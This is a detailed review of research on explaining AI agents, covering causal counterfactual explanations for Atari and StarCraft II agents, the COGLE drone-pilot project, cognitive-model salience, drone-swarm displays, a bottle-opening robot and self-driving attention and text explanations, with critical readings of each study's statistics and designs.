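The concepts matter because the network's input is only pixels. Druce and colleagues give the example of a vision system that misses a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that the system would have detected the pedestrian in brighter clothes. But clothing isn't an input to the network, and editing pixels can be misleading, as with the blurred Atari screens.

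Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, set out the mathematics and tried it on image classifiers. They define the effect of a concept on an outcome as

effect = P(outcome | do(x), Z) − P(outcome | Z)

where do(x) means that the experimenter sets the concept to the value x, and Z is other evidence about the situation, excluding anything the concept itself affects. Suppose an agent turns west at a certain kind of junction 50% of the time, but only 10% of the time after researchers remove a nearby enemy. Removing the enemy has an effect of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Recorded games alone could mislead here, because junctions with an enemy nearby may also differ in other ways, such as how much of the board the agent has covered.

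The team first applied this idea to an agent in Amidar, the board-covering game. Say the agent is heading north and turns west as an enemy approaches. To explain the turn, the researchers would:

1. Pause the game and save its state.
2. Remove the enemy from a copy of that state, leaving everything else alone.
3. Let the agent choose again and record its action.
4. Repeat this with other concepts and situations, and fit a causal model to the recorded choices.
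5. Search the model for a change that would have kept the agent heading north.
6. Put that change into words.

The resulting explanation would be that the agent went west to avoid the enemy, and would have kept going in the same direction if the enemy had not been there. Druce and colleagues give almost exactly this example of what they wanted. Their system could not produce sensible explanations of this kind because the agent did not react consistently when they changed the game.

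### An agent that had learned its lines

After a lot of debugging, the team began to suspect the agent instead of the explanation software. The agent usually finished all or most of the first level, and it seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, moving toward one and then turning into a side street at the last moment. But its score fell sharply when the researchers removed enemies, marked parts of the board as visited or moved the player. Druce and colleagues compare the agent to an actor who storms out of a room because it's in the script. The actor can't say what would have happened in a different version of the scene, because the script contains only one.

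Members of the group measured this weakness in detail. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an editable version of Amidar and trained a DQN agent on the ordinary game. They then started it in states it could never have met in training. To check that a good agent could still score well, they also trained a separate agent on each kind of change:

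| Change made before play began | Score of an agent trained with that change, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| Add one line segment | 94% |
| Start the player somewhere else | 90% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Move one enemy up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The ordinary agent did worst with filled segments and new starting positions. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered one segment. In one example, filling one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, although this left less of the level to complete. The table shows that an agent could learn to play well under both changes, so the altered games were not simply too hard. The evidence on missing enemies is less clear because even an agent trained under that condition scored only 14%.

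The agent also overestimated its future reward in unfamiliar states, while its errors in ordinary play were small and went in both directions. A user who relied on its Q-values would have seen values that were too high just when the agent was about to fail.

More varied training helped the agent handle changes to the game. In the altered games, an agent that had begun each training game with 50 random actions scored almost twice as much as the ordinary agent. Training for longer raised the score in the ordinary game but made the agent slightly worse at handling changes.

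Druce and colleagues found the same problem with other algorithms and games. Every algorithm they tried did well in its training environment and poorly when that environment changed, even subtly. In CoinRun, a game designed to provide many levels, PPO handled 90% of new levels after training on 10,000, compared with 80% for DQN. In a pole-balancing task with unfamiliar starting positions, PPO lasted the full 500 steps in 92% of tests and DQN in 82%. The choice of algorithm therefore affects how much coherent strategy there is to explain.

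Researchers still find this weakness in Atari agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered games, mostly in ways that should make them easier, such as stopping all the traffic in a game about crossing a road. About 130 people each practised one game and then played an altered version. Average human scores rose clearly in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the deep learning algorithm that held up best, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them.

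### Telling users when to trust the agent

Since the team could not give good reasons for individual moves, it built an interface to show when the agent was likely to perform well. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the interface and a study of it, which they had first presented in 2019. A graph tracks two measures during the game. The first is the error in the agent's estimates of its future reward:

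value error = Σ |Q(s, a) − V(s)|

V(s) is the discounted reward that the agent actually collects from state s onward, and the sum runs from the current moment to the end of the game. If the agent expects 12 points from a state and collects 11, that state adds 1 to the error. If it collects only 2, the state adds 10. The system has to play the game to its end to find V, so it can't calculate this measure live.

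The second measure is the distance to the nearest state from training:

distance = min ‖F(s*) − F(s)‖²

F(s) is the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces for the current state, and the minimum is over all the stored training states s*. Comparing these lists shows how similarly the network represents two states. A small error is better evidence that the agent can generalise when the state is far from the training data, because a small error in a familiar state may only reflect memorisation.

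The interface also ran experiments on the game, using the editable Toybox version of Amidar. In one "what if" scenario, the system marked a segment as already visited and let the agent play on. A green border meant the agent earned more than 75% of its usual reward, and a red border meant it earned less. Other scenarios added a segment or moved the player. Short narrative statements explained what the two measures on the graph implied.

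Eighteen people took part in the study, some using this interface and some using one without explanations. They watched three agents, one trained on the ordinary game and two on varied versions, and then rated positive statements from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | With explanations | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.32 | 2.60 | .058 |
| Acceptance | 4.02 | 2.67 | .03 |

The abstract and conclusion report that explanations increased trust, but the difference was not statistically significant. The p-value for trust matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .12. The reported statistics fit 12 participants better than 18, unless the researchers corrected for unequal variance between the groups.

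The increase in acceptance was significant, but all four acceptance questions were about the interface, such as whether it helped people understand how the agent would perform in different conditions. An interface with graphs and "what if" scenarios should score higher on this than a plain video, even if users learn little from it. People who received explanations also had about 15 minutes of training, while the others had less than five.

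Higher trust may not have been the right goal for agents that could fail after a small change. The questionnaire averaged ratings of whether the agent "performs well" with ratings of whether participants could judge when to trust it. A good explanation of a brittle agent might lower the first rating and raise the second, leaving the average unchanged.

For 36 frozen game states, participants in the study predicted how well the agents would perform, not their next moves. People with explanations did only slightly better, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*, had found a similar pattern when 22 people used CAMEL with a pedestrian detector. Trust and acceptance rose, but participants did not get better at predicting the system's output.

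### Too many possible reasons

The team then used a small StarCraft II game in which marines defend a base against waves of enemies. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page in a collection of explanation tools, describes the causal model for this game. The model uses quantities a player would understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. It searches for values that would change the agent's action and reports them in a sentence, for example that the agent would have moved to another location if more than two enemies had been in the top half.

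The model predicted the agent's actions with over 99% accuracy on recorded data it had not trained on, much better than the causal models in the previous section did in most of their test worlds. However, XAITK describes the model's training data as several hundred episodes of the agent's play, without mentioning experimental changes. High accuracy on similar episodes doesn't guarantee that the model is right about situations the agent rarely meets, which a counterfactual may describe.

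Even with a perfect model, designers must still choose what to tell the user. Almost every decision has many counterfactuals, because one large change or several small ones may each be enough to alter it. Druce and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle about flowers that died because nobody watered them. The flowers would have survived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people consider only the gardener's failure relevant because the gardener was supposed to do it. The causal model does not represent that difference. The team considered giving users a ranked list of counterfactuals but found no general way to rank them.

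Users may also need different concepts in each new setting. In RELAX, a later project for the US Air Force, Charles River Analytics is developing an "explanation dictionary" of concepts that operators understand. Causal models then relate these concepts to the agent's decisions.

### "It is scared of the big enemies"

In the final user study, people played StarCraft II with a helper agent. They controlled two groups of five marines and could hand one group over to the agent. The researchers had planted faults that made the agents fail in about a third of the waves. One agent stopped attacking and walked toward the enemies whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

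The participants had typically played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and were used to commercial games, where designers make sure computer-controlled characters behave sensibly. During pilot tests, some saw a few bad failures, decided the agent was terrible and were reluctant to use it again. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. Many described the agent as if it were a person, saying it got overwhelmed or was scared of big enemies. One participant credited an agent with seeking out the biggest enemy and controlling its marines individually. Druce and colleagues give this as an example of the elaborate stories people told about simple behaviour, such as attacking whatever was nearest.

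Participants often held on to these theories even after being warned about what the agent could do. To counter them, the researchers led participants through the interface, had them read explanations aloud and say what they meant several times, and showed them clearly contrasting examples of good and bad play. Participants explored the explanations on their own only after this coaching, so the final results reflect the coaching as well as the causal model.

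Druce and colleagues compared how people performed alone, with the agent before any explanations, and with the agent after explanations. They report that explanations improved both mental models and game scores, with no significant improvement without them. Participants became better at choosing when to use the agent. Some also worked around its faults, for example by positioning their own marines to draw enemies away from the bottom left of the map. This is strong evidence of useful understanding, because people applied what they had learned in a way the explanations had not described. But the explanations came last, so practice may account for some of the gain.

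The planted faults also made this agent much easier to explain than the one in Amidar. Each fault followed a fixed rule about positions, health or numbers of units, and the explanations used the same kinds of quantities. Users have no such rule to learn when an agent fails unpredictably across thousands of situations.

People who watch an agent learn can make the opposite mistake and see too little purpose in its behaviour. *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) analyses 816 statements from an earlier study of how observers make sense of learning agents. Observers often mistook exploration for randomness or concluded that an agent was not learning. Many seemed to equate learning with visible success, although an agent's value estimates can improve long before its behaviour does. Hilpert and colleagues propose showing users how large the agent's recent prediction errors have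 been, but they have tested this signal only in simulation.

### What to tell people about a brittle agent

Some brittle agents follow a simple rule that isn't the one people expect, so Druce and colleagues go too far in calling their Amidar agent's actions "fundamentally unexplainable". Blüml and colleagues describe Pong agents that work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball. Saliency maps of such an agent highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would think it was tracking the ball directly. Researchers exposed the shortcut by changing the opponent's behaviour. A user who knows about the shortcut can predict that the agent will play badly if the opponent's paddle stops moving.

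Druce, Harradon and Tittle suspected that the Amidar agent also had a shortcut, using the enemies as a signal for what to do next. The enemies move at a constant speed along fixed tracks, so an agent that had memorised a route could use their positions to tell how far along the route it was. This would explain why the agent played worse with fewer enemies, but the researchers did not test this idea directly.

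When nobody can find such a rule, an honest explanation should describe how the agent behaved in the experiments. For the turn in Amidar, the explanation might be that the agent turned west as an enemy approached, that it still turned west in six of ten trials (an invented figure) without the enemy, and that its score usually collapses when the board differs from the one it trained on. This is less satisfying than being told the agent was avoiding an enemy, and it helps little in predicting the next move. But it would stop a test pilot from relying on the agent to avoid enemies in a new setting.

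The explanation should also list the changes the researchers tried. An agent might get green borders for an added segment, a filled segment and a new starting position, and still fail when an enemy moves differently.

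## Choosing between simulated drones: the COGLE project

In the last CAMEL study, people decided when to hand some of their marines to a helper agent. COGLE (COmmon Ground Learning and Explanation), another DARPA project, gave users two imperfect AI drone pilots and asked which was better for the job. The drones carry supplies to field units in simulated mountains. PARC led the project, with partners at Carnegie Mellon, West Point and the universities of Edinburgh and Michigan. COGLE stayed close to DARPA's original scenario, in which an operator decides what to delegate to a drone.

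### Two pilots and one mission

Gunning describes a system with three layers. In the learning layer, neural networks learn to fly. The cognitive layer uses ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and decision-making, to restate what the networks do in terms a person would use. The explanation layer is the display the user works with.

*Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the drones' world, where the missions were to find lost hikers and bring them food, water, first aid or radios. The world is a three-dimensional grid that keeps some of the limits of real flight. The drones have fixed wings, so they can't stop in the air or turn on the spot. At each step a drone picks one of five directions, from hard left to hard right, and climbs, descends or stays level. That makes 15 moves, and a sixteenth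 action drops the package. Whether the package survives depends on the terrain below.

Here is an invented mission. A field unit is camped in a wooded valley behind a ridge. Pilot A flies over the ridge and drops the package from high up. Pilot B goes around the ridge, descends and drops it in a clearing. *Explaining autonomous drones* describes three kinds of explanation, which might look like this:

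- **What:** B's route is longer, but its package falls a shorter distance and lands on open ground.
- **Why:** B is able to fly low near trees, and A is not.
- **Where:** A map highlights the trees beside B's route and the ridge beneath A's.

The "why" explanation depends on counterfactual experiments. For example, to find out whether A can fly low, researchers could rerun the mission without the ridge. If A still drops the package from high up, the ridge was not the reason. The user then learns something about A that applies to other missions, which they couldn't learn from a description of one flight.

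### A small effect on learning

In COGLE's user study, participants saw the explanations after making their decisions. The researchers wanted to know whether people would form their own understanding of the two pilots and learn to choose the better one without help. The explanations had only a small effect on this ability. Participants did not learn to judge the many success factors in complex missions as well as the AI pilots did.

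The team explains the result mainly by the combinatorial nature of the task. The risks of a mission vary with the terrain, the pilot's decisions and the goal, and these factors interact. Even in the early grid world, 15 possible moves at each step allow about 577 billion sequences of ten moves, though many would end in a crash. Four kinds of supplies give 16 possible combinations of needs. A reader of the explanation of the invented mission learns that B did better in a wooded valley behind a ridge, but still has to guess which pilot would do better if the ridge were lower or the unit were camped on bare rock. People who had studied reward bars similarly struggled to apply them to a new map.

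The COGLE team proposed giving the explanations before the user decides, so that users would read about the mission in front of them instead of having to generalise from earlier ones. This is sensible for an operator who will always have the system at hand, but it changes what a study measures. An explanation that sets out the advantages of the better plan nearly gives away the answer. A participant could choose well by agreeing with the system, without learning anything about the pilots or developing the useful skill of knowing when to disagree.

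The team made this proposal after reflecting on the study and does not appear to have tested it. The publication list on project leader Mark Stefik's page, *COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation)*, has nothing later than the 2021 article. The team did demonstrate another response to imperfect pilots, automatically combining the knowledge of several pilots to find plans that none of them had found alone.

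### A model that remembers what the agent did

The Carnegie Mellon members of the team worked on the cognitive layer. Their model imitates an agent by remembering examples of its behaviour, much as a person might expect it to do what it did last time. It works in four steps:

1. Record many situations in terms a person would use, such as "tree two squares ahead", along with what the agent did.
2. Compare a new situation with every record and score the similarity.
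3. Turn the scores into probabilities of recalling each record, so that similar ones count for more.
4. Average the recorded actions, weighted by these probabilities.

In symbols, the prediction is

u = Σ P_j d_j

where d_j is the action in record j and P_j is the probability of recalling it. Suppose the model has two records. With a tree one square ahead the drone turned (d = 1), and with a tree five squares ahead it flew straight on (d = 0). Now there is a tree two squares ahead. If similarity is minus the difference in distance, the scores are −1 and −3, and the usual formula for converting them, e^score divided by the sum of both such terms, gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The model therefore predicts a turn with probability 0.88. With the tree three squares away, the two records would match equally well and the prediction would fall to 0.50.

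The researchers call the slope of this prediction cognitive salience. In the example, it is −0.21 per square at a distance of two squares, so the distance matters a lot. A feature that can change without affecting the prediction has a salience of zero. Unlike a saliency map of pixels, cognitive salience describes features that a user can name.

Somers and colleagues demonstrate this on a faulty program for loading packages. It always loaded food and radios and never loaded water, whatever the hiker needed. They recorded its behaviour for all 16 combinations of needs, then used the model to predict what it would load for a hiker who did not need water. The model correctly predicted that the program would load no water, which was the right choice for that hiker. But every feature had zero salience for water, a sign that the program would also have ignored a request for it. For first aid, the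 salience values for the other three needs were close to zero, as they should be. An operator who saw only successful deliveries could easily miss the water fault. However, the researchers had planted the faults, and they presented the display as a prototype without testing it on operators.

They also applied the method to a trained drone that usually reached the hiker, but sometimes took a bizarre path or circled many times before dropping its package. In one scene, trees blocked every direction except diagonally left. The researchers were surprised that the trees at the drone's altitude had high salience and the open square had low salience. They concluded that the drone seemed to be avoiding danger rather than seeking safe squares. Like the explanations people drew from Atari saliency maps, this is a hypothesis that would need a test, such as moving a tree. The hypothesis also doesn't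 explain why the drone sometimes circled.

The prediction in this scene was less reliable than the one for the loading program. Because there were so many moves, the model averaged their code numbers, got 6.8 and rounded it to 7, the code for the correct move. Averaging codes can go badly wrong if, for example, half the similar records show a hard left turn and half a hard right, because the average could be a move straight ahead into a tree.

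### Does the agent have the concept?

An agent may also fail because it lacks a distinction that people take for granted. Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues studied a StarCraft II agent in *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*. The agent could walk to a green beacon for a small reward or an orange one for a large reward, and it always clicked on the orange beacon when there was one. If the green beacon was between the agent and the orange one, the agent walked into it and got the small reward. Either the agent had not learned to go around the green beacon, or it did not represent it as an obstacle.

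To find out, the researchers gave the cognitive model an expert's knowledge of the game, including the rule "go around" for blocked paths. They stored each example with a list of 256 numbers from the agent's network. In a new scene, the model retrieved the example with the most similar numbers and predicted the action stored with it. If the network distinguished blocked from clear paths, the model should have predicted "go around" mainly for blocked ones. It predicted this action in 64% of blocked scenes and 51% of clear ones. A separate analysis that grouped similar network states showed the two kinds of scene overlapping completely. The researchers concluded that the agent lacked the concept of blocking.

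That fits the agent's behaviour, but the 256 numbers came from a part of the network that chooses the type of action, such as a click. Another part chooses where to click. The researchers had picked the first part because it was insensitive to position, so it was unlikely to hold information about whether one beacon stood in front of another.

The same approach can model a person. *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues, 2020) uses a small grid game in which a player has to reach a goal guarded by a predator. The best strategy is to stand still two steps away, which lures the predator out. The researchers fitted one model to 500 games by a trained agent and another to 500 games by an expert human player. On games held back for testing, the models predicted about 85% of the agent's moves and 75% of the human's. The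 models also showed that the human preferred to walk straight toward the predator before waiting, while the agent approached diagonally.

*Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture* (Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues, 2021) argues that representing both the user and the agent as cognitive models makes it possible to identify where they differ. XAITK's *Cognitive Models for Common Ground Modeling* suggests using such differences to infer whether a user needs an explanation. In COGLE, that could mean explaining only the missions on which the user is likely to misjudge a pilot.

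There are two obstacles. First, the human player was one of the researchers, and few users will play 500 games. Second, the model predicts what a person would do in the agent's place, which may differ from what the person expects the agent to do. Someone who always walks straight toward the predator may know that the agent doesn't.

### Watching several drones at once

COGLE's users compared two plans for one mission, but an operator supervising several drones in flight has much less time to read explanations. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this problem with simulated search missions. Their drones follow programmed rules, such as flying lower and slower in mist, so the system can state the rule behind each change, although the explanation is still wrong if the drone has misread the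 scene.

The researchers first showed recorded missions to 26 students familiar with drones. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. The researchers then redesigned the display so that a short label beside each drone showed the event and the response. A larger box with reasons, flight changes and video frames appeared only when the drone's confidence was low.

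In the main study, 78 online workers each watched one of five recordings of about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. Two of the recordings showed one drone correctly detecting a person while another reported mist that wasn't there. One of these two used only the short labels, and the other used the detailed boxes.

| Online workers | Short labels | Detailed boxes |
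|---|---|---|
| Understood both drones' actions | 64% | 48% |
| Average share of questions about the mission answered correctly | 39.5% | 32% |
| Median workload score | 86.0 | 84.5 |

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that detailed explanations reduced people's awareness of the situation. The direction of the effect is plausible and matches the overload that Anderson and colleagues suspected in their strategy game. But with 78 people split among five recordings, each recording had about 16 viewers, so the gap between 64% and 48% amounts to two or three people. Workload was also nearly the same with short labels, and the most common complaint was that things were happening too fast, which suggests that the simultaneous events were a heavier burden than the extra text.

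People were also poor at noticing when a drone was wrong. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Online workers answered only 23% of the questions about this mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a mission in which a single drone correctly recognised mist. Five of the seven experienced viewers also believed there was a person. The researchers say that explanations made people more inclined to trust the drones when they were wrong, but every recording included explanations, so the study can't separate their effect from ordinary trust in a machine.

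Showing details only when a drone is unsure gives the operator less to read, but it helps least with confident mistakes. The drone that followed the object had high confidence, so viewers saw only a short label. *Towards Explainability for a Civilian UAV Fleet Management using an Agent-based Approach* (2019) proposes an assistant program that filters the explanations from a fleet of delivery drones and lets the operator open the full set at any time. Such a filter could also hide a confident mistake unless it accounts for the consequences of an error. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend prioritising actions that could jeopardise the mission and prompting operators to check the video when a detection is doubtful.

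Someone choosing between COGLE's pilots before take-off would have more time to read, so overload should be less of a problem. They could still accept a wrong recommendation because it came with a reason. A test of COGLE's proposal would therefore need to include some missions where the system recommends the worse drone, and count how often people overrule it.

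## A bottle-opening robot and a self-driving car: explanation, prediction and trust

COGLE's drones existed only in simulation, but two other teams in DARPA's program explained systems that act in the physical world or on recordings of it. UCLA's robot opened medicine bottles, and Berkeley's neural network learned from dashcam video how to control a car. XAITK's *Explaining Robot Behaviour* lists the robot under autonomy, and Gunning and Aha list Berkeley's vehicle control there too. However, both systems learned largely from human demonstrations, not from reward as a reinforcement learning agent does.

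Without rewards, these systems have no Q-values to break down in a bar chart or use to pick out high-stakes moments. The researchers instead showed users the steps a system was planning, the forces it measured, or the parts of the road scene that its network weighted most heavily. Both teams also measured trust.

### A glove, a grammar and a model of touch

Learning to open safety caps from video is hard because video doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) therefore recorded people opening bottles while wearing a glove with 26 force sensors and 15 motion sensors. They collected 64 demonstrations with three bottles. One had no lock, one had a cap that people must push while twisting, and one had a cap that they must pinch.

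The robot was a Baxter, a two-armed research model with simple grippers. It couldn't copy a five-fingered hand directly, so the researchers trained a touch model that works in three steps:

1. It compresses 80 measurements of a human hand's pose and forces into eight numbers.
2. It converts the gripper's position and three force readings into the eight numbers a human hand would have produced at the same point in the task.
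3. It predicts the next action from those eight numbers and the current action.

A second model treats actions as words and demonstrations as sentences. An algorithm works out a grammar from the recorded sequences. The grammar specifies the orders in which actions can occur and how often people choose each option. It uses all the robot's previous actions but not what the gripper senses. The touch model responds to the forces but can't plan several steps ahead.

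To choose an action, the robot combines the two. Suppose it has just grasped a cap, and the models give these (invented) probabilities:

| Next action | Grammar | Touch model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Pinch | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Pull | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The robot pinches the cap, although the grammar alone would favour pushing. It can't pull yet, because this grammar doesn't allow pulling straight after grasping.

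The researchers had the robot try each of five bottles 31 times, including two bottles that were not in the demonstrations. It succeeded significantly more often with both models together than with the grammar alone (p = .0015) or the touch model alone (p < .001). Used alone, the two models did about equally well overall (p = .72), but the touch model did better on the pinch lock. The grammar alone did slightly better on the training bottle without a lock and better on unfamiliar bottles.

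### Five ways to watch the robot

The user study had 150 participants, all students at UCLA, in five groups of 30. Each person watched one video in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed to open the same bottle. The groups differed in what appeared beside the videos:

- **No explanation:** the video only
- **Symbolic steps:** a live display of the robot's plan, based on the grammar
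- **Touch display:** a live picture of the gripper, coloured from green to red as the force increased
- **Both:** the symbolic steps and the touch display
- **Text summary:** a description after each video of why the robot had succeeded or failed, such as a list of the key actions and how often it performed them

The researchers wrote the text summaries themselves from the robot's action plan. The live displays came from the models that chose the robot's actions.

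Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. Next, they watched a new, successful attempt on the same bottle with no explanation. The video stopped after each action, and they chose the robot's next action from eight options. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

| Explanation | Trust rating | Next actions predicted correctly |
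|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Symbolic steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Touch display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Both | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Guessing would give 12.5%, so even the group with no explanation had learned a lot from two videos. People who saw the symbolic steps, with or without the touch display, gave significantly higher trust ratings and made significantly better predictions than that group. The touch display alone had no significant effect on either measure.

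The evidence is stronger for prediction than for trust. Five groups give ten possible comparisons on each measure, and the researchers tested each at the usual 5% level. If they had required p < .005 to correct for ten tests, the improvements in prediction from the symbolic steps (p = .004) and from both displays (p = .002) would still have been significant, but none of the differences in trust would have been.

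The prediction task was also fairly easy because it used the bottle that participants had already seen, so they could remember the order of actions. The symbolic display named those actions as they happened, whereas people with only the video had to work out whether the gripper was pushing the cap or just holding it. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from learning to recognise the actions rather than from understanding how the robot chose them.

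### Better predictions without more trust

The text summary improved predictions by 11 percentage points over no explanation (p = .036), but the average trust rating was slightly lower. The causal explanations in StarCraft II also improved predictions, with no significant change in trust.

Edmonds and colleagues count prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust because they assume people trust a robot more when they can predict what it will do. By that measure, the text summary increased trust, yet they conclude that summaries are not an effective way to gain it. It is clearer to treat the two measures as separate, because someone who correctly predicts that a robot will twist a cap without pushing it first has good reason to trust the robot less.

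The researchers suggest that the live display inspired more trust because it gave viewers the sense that the robot was actively making rational decisions. The summaries came only after the robot had finished, and they explained the failure in words, which may have kept it in people's minds. The study can't separate these possibilities because the summaries differed from the symbolic display in both timing and detail.

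Adding the touch model to the grammar significantly improved the robot's success rate, but adding the touch display to the symbolic steps raised the trust rating by only 0.7 points and prediction accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that designers may need some components to improve performance and others to build trust.

That could cause trouble if designers leave out the touch display because users don't respond to it. Suppose the robot fails on a pinch lock because it misjudges the force on the cap. The symbolic steps could still show a sensible plan, so a user would see no sign of the fault. A technician repairing the robot would need the touch display, regardless of its effect on trust.

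### The attention of a steering network

Berkeley's work began with Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. They trained a network to predict a human driver's steering from the image in front of the car, using about 16 hours of recorded driving. The network divides each image into a grid of 200 cells and calculates a score s for each. It then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

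α_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j)

where α_i is the weight of cell i and the sum runs over all the cells. The network multiplies the information from each cell by its weight before it predicts the steering. A cell with a weight close to zero therefore contributes almost nothing. Attention in this sense is part of the calculation, unlike an Atari saliency map. It did not make the steering less accurate. On one set of videos, the average error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 degrees for a comparable network without it.

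A large weight doesn't prove that a cell mattered, since later parts of the network may not use it. Kim and Canny found, for example, that the weights could be high on trees and bushes where road signs often stand. They grouped the highlighted areas into blobs, blacked out each one in the image, and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. If it didn't, they removed the blob from the picture shown to the user. This filter removed 62% of the blobs in one set of videos and 58% in another, so most of the highlighted areas on an unfiltered map would have misled a passenger.

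The filter has weaknesses. Blacking out part of a road, like blurring an Atari screen, produces an image unlike those the network was trained on. The filter also tests only one blob at a time. If the network can steer by either of two lane markings, blacking out just one may not change the steering, so the filter could wrongly remove both.

### Sentences tied to the controller

An attention map may show that the car ahead matters without showing that it is the reason for braking. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) added a second network that writes sentences such as "the car slows down because the light is red". They also extended the first network, the controller, to predict acceleration as well as changes of course.

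To train the sentence writer, the team collected descriptions of 6,984 dashcam videos, about 77 hours of driving. Online workers who knew US driving rules imagined they were driving instructors and wrote down what each driver did and why. The workers could not know the drivers' real reasons and were not describing the neural network, so the sentence writer learned what people would consider a good reason.

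The researchers distinguish between introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state, and rationalizations, which justify its output afterwards. They compared three versions:

- **Strong alignment:** the sentence writer uses the controller's own attention weights.
- **Weak alignment:** the sentence writer has its own weights, but training penalises it when they differ from the controller's.
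- **Rationalization:** the sentence writer has its own weights and no such penalty.

All three receive the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course, so even the rationalization depends partly on what the controller did.

The penalty for weak alignment is proportional to

Σ α_i log(α_i / β_i)

where α_i is the controller's weight for cell i and β_i is the sentence writer's. Say the controller puts 0.7 of its attention on the car ahead and 0.3 on the rest of the scene. If the sentence writer's weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is 0.7 log 7 + 0.3 log ⅓ = 1.03. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it falls to 0.02, so training pushes the sentence writer toward the car.

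In one example, the controller's attention was on a vehicle in front. The explanations from the aligned versions mentioned that this vehicle was moving slowly, while the rationalization left it out and mentioned that the car was turning right. Both could sound reasonable to a passenger, but only the first refers to something the controller had given weight to.

Human judges barely preferred the aligned sentences. Three people rated each sentence for 250 stretches of video, and the researchers counted a sentence as correct if at least two of the raters did.

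| Version | Correct description of the action | Correct reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak alignment | 93.5% | 66.0% |
| Rationalization | 92.8% | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 90.8% | 62.4% |

Weak alignment and rationalization differed by five of the 250 reasons. Strong alignment, which ties the sentences most closely to the controller, came last. Kim and colleagues suspect that the controller gives weight to places where a stop sign could be, which may cause the sentence generator to make mistakes when there isn't one.

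These ratings can't show which version is most faithful. The judges assessed whether a reason was correct for the scene, and a reason can be correct for the scene but wrong about the controller. The automatic scores have the same limitation, because they measure how closely the sentences match those written by people. A more direct test would be to remove the vehicle in front from the scene and check whether the controller still slowed down. The researchers left a step in this direction, causal filtering of the attention maps, to future work.

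Alignment also controls only where the sentence writer gets its information, not how it describes that information. Both networks might weight the vehicle in front heavily, but the sentence might say that the vehicle is moving slowly when the controller is responding to its brake lights.

To make the attention easier to describe, the researchers trained the controller to concentrate its weights on fewer cells. This improved the sentences' scores but made the controller slightly less accurate. At the setting they used for the human ratings, the average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

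### A car that takes advice

An explanation may reveal a mistake without giving the passenger any way to correct it. *Explainable and Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles*, Jinkyu Kim's doctoral thesis at Berkeley, describes the explainable controllers as brittle and potentially unsafe in situations unlike their training data. It proposes advice in ordinary language as a remedy. The controller in *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) could already use advice about where to direct its attention and what to do, but a person had to supply it during the drive.

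Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, built general advice into the training. Their system works in this order:

1. One network writes an observation about the scene, such as "the road is wet".
2. A second network turns the observation into a command, such as "slow down".
3. The controller uses the command and the image to predict the car's speed and its path over the next three seconds.

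The second network learned its rules from the driving instructors' descriptions, which pair reasons with actions. A passenger can also replace the system's observation with a better one.

In the 2018 system, the component that wrote the sentences ran after the controller, so its sentences could not affect the driving. Here the words come first and influence the car's path, so there is a better case for treating them as part of the reason for what the car does. They may not be the whole reason, because the controller also receives the image.

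The researchers tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator. It failed to stop at a red light in heavy rain and at a stop marking on the road. They then gave it the advice "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign", and its failure rate fell.

Kim and colleagues measured trust by recruiting 20 people online and splitting them into two groups of ten. One group saw only how the car behaved, while the other also saw attention maps, written explanations, and the car's behaviour before and after it received advice. Participants said why they thought the system had failed and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Explanations raised trust slightly, and seeing the car take advice raised it further. The researchers call the second increase significant but give no test result or average ratings.

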